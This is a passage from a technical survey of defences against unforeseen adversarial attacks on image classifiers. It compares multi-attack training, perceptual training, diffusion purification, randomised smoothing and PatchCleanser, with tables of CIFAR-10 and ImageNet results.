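MultiRobustBench gives mixed evidence for overfitting. Dai and colleagues trained networks against perturbations within an LPIPS limit and tested them after every five passes through the training images. The average score generally rose during training while the worst-case score fell, as expected if the networks were specialising. But the fall came from elastic warps alone, and adding those warps to the training made little difference. It should have helped if the only problem was that the networks had never seen them.

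Networks trained on L∞ or L2 noise lost most of their worst-case score in the first 50 epochs. That loss means little, because a network that has learned almost nothing classifies about 10% of images correctly under any attack.

Network size might also matter. Networks with 18 or 34 layers generally scored higher than those with 50 or 101, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the larger ones overfit to the attacks they trained on. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the results for recolouring and one kind of warp, where the larger networks tended to have better worst-case scores. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks also did better on unforeseen attacks in the revised ImageNet-UA, but they had no adversarial training and so could not have overfit to it.

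### When carry-over only looks real

A network can seem to resist an unforeseen attack because the test is too mild. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained against L2 noise did well against small elastic warps and failed against large ones. Suppose a tester compares a noise-trained network with a warp-trained one at three strengths:

| Strength of warp | Noise-trained network | Warp-trained network | Score |
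|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 84% | 95 |
| Medium | 45% | 75% | 60 |
| Strong | 6% | 60% | 10 |

Testing only mild warps would suggest that nearly all the robustness carries over, but the score over all three strengths is about 60 (100 × 131/219).

For ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues set each attack's range of strengths using networks trained against that attack. The range starts roughly where such a network's accuracy begins to drop noticeably, and ends where its accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. They then chose six strengths in this range that, as a group, were about as difficult as those of the L∞ attack. The main score in the revised version uses only one medium strength per attack, so it gives less information about where each network begins to fail.

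Testing with random changes can also give the wrong impression of which model is more robust. In the revision's tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy under the eight core attacks without optimisation, while the L∞-trained one averaged 40.6%. When the attacks were optimised, the ordinary model fell to 1.6% and the L∞-trained one to 10.0%.

Gradient masking can also make robustness to one kind of attack appear to carry over to another. The threshold in the L∞-trained MNIST network makes the gradient zero for every black pixel, so PGD has no gradient to indicate which pixels to brighten. The network kept high accuracy under L1 and L2 attacks that follow gradients, but attacks that used only the network's predictions found the adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

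## Can a defence cover attacks it has not seen?

Because robustness to one attack carries over poorly to others, a defender may train against several attacks at once, choose a broader perturbation set, clean up each image before classifying it, or prove that no change in a given set can alter the classifier's output. Each option depends on an assumption about what future attackers will do.

### Training against several attacks

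Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of extending adversarial training to n attacks. Let Aᵢ(x) be the altered image that attack i makes from x. Maximum training uses only the most damaging version of each image:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maxᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y) ]

Average training uses all of them:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y) ]

Suppose noise produces a loss of 0.2 on some image and a warp produces 2.0. Maximum training minimises only the warp's loss, while average training minimises the mean of the two, 1.1, which falls if the model improves on either attack.

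Both methods run every attack on every batch, so training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Under each attack, the resulting networks also have error rates usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against that attack alone.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that neither method necessarily minimises the worst-case error, and that both can settle on unexpected compromises between attacks. CIFAR-10 results from Laidlaw and colleagues show how uneven these compromises can be. The "all four" column gives the share of images that survive every one of the four attacks before it:

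| Training | Clean | L∞ noise | L2 noise | Warps | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| One of the four, at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of the four | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
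| Maximum of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Picking one attack at random for each training step avoids the extra computation, but the resulting network was almost as weak against the four attacks together as an ordinary network. Average training left the network weak against warps, while maximum training made it stronger against warps but weaker against noise. None of the three methods gave much protection against the LPIPS attack, which was not used in training.

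Training on a weak attack can also teach a network to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in MNIST networks trained against L∞ noise, and found it again when they trained networks against L∞, L1 and L2 noise together. Attacks that didn't use gradients cut the jointly trained networks' accuracy to about 52%.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list of attacks with one broad set, containing every image within a fixed LPIPS distance d of the original:

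min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

One moderate LPIPS limit can cover noise, warps and recolourings, whereas an L∞ limit wide enough to cover them all would be far too large to train on. To save time, training uses a faster version of the penalty-based attack that doesn't search for the best penalty and sometimes exceeds the limit. The LPIPS distance can be computed with a separate network, such as AlexNet, or with the classifier itself, in which case the distance measure changes as the classifier learns.

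The AlexNet version did better against the four attacks together than maximum training did, although it had not trained on any of them. It also took about a quarter of the time to train. Against warps, it kept 64.5% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for a network trained specifically on them. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a JPEG attack added, the best perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy against all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

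It is debatable how far these attacks count as unforeseen. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS set contains a large portion of the images the other attacks can produce. Training therefore covered much of the same range of images, even though it did not use those attacks.

The network is weak even against perturbations within the set it was trained on. The AlexNet version was trained with an LPIPS limit of 1, but a full-strength LPIPS attack with a limit of only 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. On the ImageNet classes, the best accuracy against this attack was 2.4%.

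### Keeping features stable

The theorem by Dai and colleagues limits the extra loss from an unforeseen attack in terms of V(h, T), the variation of the network's features over the larger set T. Because T is unknown, they add an assumption about the training set of changes, S: some increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network under consideration. The bound then becomes

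loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · s(V(h, S))

A defender can measure and reduce V(h, S) without knowing T. For example, if s(v) = 4v and the features vary by 0.05 under known attacks, they can vary by at most 0.2 under the new ones.

This leads to a training method, variation regularisation, which adds a penalty for unstable features to the usual adversarial loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) + λ · max over x₁, x₂ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

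The penalty requires another search on each image to find the two permitted versions whose features differ most. In the CIFAR-10 results below, both networks were trained against L∞ noise of 8/255. In the last four rows, the attacker could also use that noise if it did more damage.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| L∞ noise, 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
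| L∞ noise, 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| L2 noise, 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Warps | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these and recolouring | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against warps, but it did not help against L2 noise and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. It worked better with perceptual training. At a training limit of 1, accuracy under the LPIPS attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

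The weak point is the function s, which can't exist for networks in general if S contains only the original image, because the features then don't vary under S but could still vary by any amount under T. Dai and colleagues proved that s exists for L∞, L2 and similar noise when the features are a linear function of the image, under a mild condition. For real networks they have only measurements, which cover only L∞ and L2 noise. Across 315 saved networks for each of two kinds of training, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation. They acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

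### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A defender can leave the classifier alone and try to remove the perturbation first. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, adds random noise to the incoming image:

x(t) = √α(t) · x_a + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Here x_a is the attacked image, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation. The noise is meant to hide the attack but leave enough of the object for the diffusion model to reconstruct it.

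Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, whatever the attack. But too much noise also destroys the object, so the defender has to choose the amount, t. The best t was 0.075 for L∞ attacks, 0.1 for L2 attacks and 0.15 for warps, so a good choice still depends on the attack.

In its first tests, against AutoAttack at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best comparable adversarially trained network kept 65.2%. In a separate test with one fixed setting, DiffPure kept 70.0% against L∞ noise, 70.9% against L2 noise and 55.0% against warps. Nie and colleagues warned at the time that it was too slow for real-time use and could not handle colour changes.

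Later tests found much lower accuracy. An attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues had instead reconstructed the gradients by solving another equation, which introduces numerical errors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a shorter denoising process that removes the same amount of noise and is small enough to differentiate directly. With the same PGD attack, accuracy was 74.4% using the reconstructed gradients and 46.8% using gradients from the shorter process.

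DiffPure's answers also vary randomly between runs. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing one purified copy underestimates the danger from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) fixed errors in earlier gradient code and tested many copies. They also tested a stronger defence, which classifies several purified copies and returns the most common answer.

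| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original test by Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| PGD with the gradients of Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack by Kassis and colleagues, correct on all 10 copies | 17.2% |
| The same attack, majority vote of 10 copies | 39.5% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 copies | 3.1% |

These tests did not all use the same classifier, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, but the drops are far larger than either of these facts is likely to explain.

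The low-frequency attack uses a separate smoothing filter at each position to make neighbouring pixels change together. Added noise, like a camera, obscures fine detail more easily than coarse patterns. The attack limits LPIPS distance to 0.05 rather than limiting the change to each pixel. Kassis and colleagues took that limit from earlier work and did not ask people to label the results, though the limit is tight. Accuracy still fell to 0.8% with an adversarially trained classifier.

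Much of DiffPure's apparent strength seems to have come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reached this conclusion by attacking purifiers whose random choices the attacker knew. The original DiffPure paper also contains some evidence for this, since accuracy under attack was only 39.9% when the denoising steps were not random. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers rarely restore the clean image and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

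Newer purifiers reportedly do better. *TARO* (2026) describes one as substantially more robust to the low-frequency attack, which cut the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to zero. Outsiders need to check such results, because the accuracy of another purifier, MimicDiffusion, fell from a reported 92.7% to 25.8% under majority vote once Kassis and colleagues computed its gradients properly. Purification may still help against attackers who don't know it is being used. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent that reads web pages against such attackers and found 85.0% accuracy with purification, versus at most 40.0% with comparable simple treatments such as JPEG compression.

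### Updating the model after deployment

Under continual adaptive robustness, the defender watches for new kinds of attack and retrains the deployed model when one appears, instead of trying to resist every attack from the start. According to *Auto-ART*, later work by Dai and others set out this approach as a goal and tested a training method on more than 100 combinations of attacks. The method adds a penalty on the network's class scores so that the network loses less robustness to old attacks when it learns to resist a new one.

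With this approach, a new attack may succeed until the defender notices it, learns to reproduce it and finishes retraining. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, which would let a few bad images through, but not for a car approaching a junction. Retraining also doesn't guarantee protection against the next kind of attack.

### What a proof covers

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established as a certified defence in 2019, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise has a standard deviation of σ at every pixel value. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has at most p_B, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer:

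R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 1.28 for p_A = 0.9 and −1.28 for p_B = 0.1, so with σ = 0.5, R = (0.5/2) × 2.56 = 0.64.

A small change to the image shifts all of its noisy copies slightly. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two classes and the change moves the copies straight towards it. If the classifier assigns 90% of the copies to one class, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from their centre, which is a distance of 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Any smaller change leaves that class with more than half of the copies.

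The proof covers any change within this radius, including ones no attacker has tried, but the radius is small. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety against L∞ noise only up to 0.64/√3,072, or just under 3/255. Turning a single pixel from black to white, or moving a sharp edge sideways by a pixel, already exceeds the radius.

More noise increases σ but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p_A. The defender must also estimate p_A from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits R to 1.23 at this noise level. Kassis and colleagues consider the thousands of samples per image too computationally demanding for practical use, and they did not test certified versions of purification. Software errors can also undermine other kinds of proof. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark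 that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Proofs for patches

A bright sticker easily exceeds any L2 radius that smoothing can certify, but it covers only part of the image. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, uses this fact. The defender chooses the largest patch to defend against, then a set of masks such that at least one of them completely hides a patch of that size wherever it is. The defence works as follows:

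1. Classify the image with each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to a clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch and mask M covers it, any version that includes M is identical to a masked clean image, so the classifier labels it correctly. The masked versions therefore can't all produce the same wrong answer in step 1. In step 2, a wrong minority answer fails because adding M produces the correct answer. If the answer under M is in the minority, it passes because it stays correct when any second mask is added. Otherwise, the majority answer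 is correct.

With 36 masks, checking one image takes 36 single-mask and 630 two-mask classifications. The guarantee holds for any pattern in the patch, but not for a larger patch, two patches that no single mask can hide, or faint noise over the whole image.

### Proofs for rotations and colour changes

Smoothing can also be applied to the settings of a transformation instead of to pixels. To certify changes in brightness, the defender adds a random amount of brightness to each copy of the whole image. Adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, as long as no value reaches black or white, so the same formula applies to the brightness setting. With σ = 0.2 and the same probabilities as before, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any uniform change in brightness of up to 0.256.

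On a CIFAR-10 image, that brightness change has an L2 length of about 14, or 22 times the radius in the pixel example. But the brightness proof applies only to changes that are the same for every pixel and colour channel, so it doesn't cover a change to one pixel. Randomly shifting red, green and blue separately would extend the proof to simple colour casts, but not to an attack that recolours the car without changing the sky.

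Rotations are harder because the computer has to fill in values between pixels. Rotating a picture by 10° and then by 20° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. A sound proof must bound that difference and subtract an allowance for it. For random angles with a standard deviation of 10°, the formula gives 12.8° before subtracting the allowance.

### The cost in clean accuracy

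Papers on defences rarely say how much accuracy a user gives up compared with an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* calculates this for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows the average loss in percentage points:

| Dataset and budget | All robust models, against the same architecture | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
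|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

Comparing models with the same architecture gives the fairest estimate of how much robustness itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often also have better designs. This comparison was possible for only 90 of the models. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the smallest loss against the best ordinary model was 4.3 points, for a hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

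This loss of clean accuracy comes from resisting one kind of noise at one budget, and broader protection tends to reduce accuracy more. Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 to 23 points, depending on the distance used. DiffPure's clean accuracy was only about seven points below that of an ordinary classifier of the same design, but most of its robustness disappeared under better attacks.

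### What must the defender assume?

| Approach | Assumption about future attacks | An attack that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum or average training | They resemble the attacks on the training list and are no stronger | A warp, if the list contains only noise |
| Perceptual training | They stay within an LPIPS limit | A visible sticker |
| Variation regularisation | Features that are stable under known attacks stay fairly stable under new ones | A change that moves features the known attacks barely touch |
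| Diffusion purification | Noise drowns them out before it hides the object | A coarse pattern or a colour change |
| Continual updating | The defender can detect and reproduce them, and can tolerate some early successes | A single attack that does serious harm |
| Randomised smoothing | Their total L2 change is below the certified radius | A sharp edge moved by one pixel |
| PatchCleanser | They use one patch of limited size | A larger patch, or faint noise everywhere |
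| Smoothing over brightness or angle | They use only that transformation, within the certified range | A small rotation with noise added |

Correctly assuming what an attacker can do guarantees robustness only for certified methods, and only on images that meet the conditions of the proof. Other methods can fail even when the attacker stays within the expected set, as the perceptually trained network did under the LPIPS attack. A proof is therefore most useful where something outside the model limits the attacker, such as a sign with room for only one small sticker. Where attackers can upload any image, broader training may stop more attacks, but nobody can predict which ones.

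Combining certified defences doesn't automatically combine their guarantees. A classifier might have one proof for patches and another for L2 noise, but neither proof covers an attack that uses a patch and noise together.
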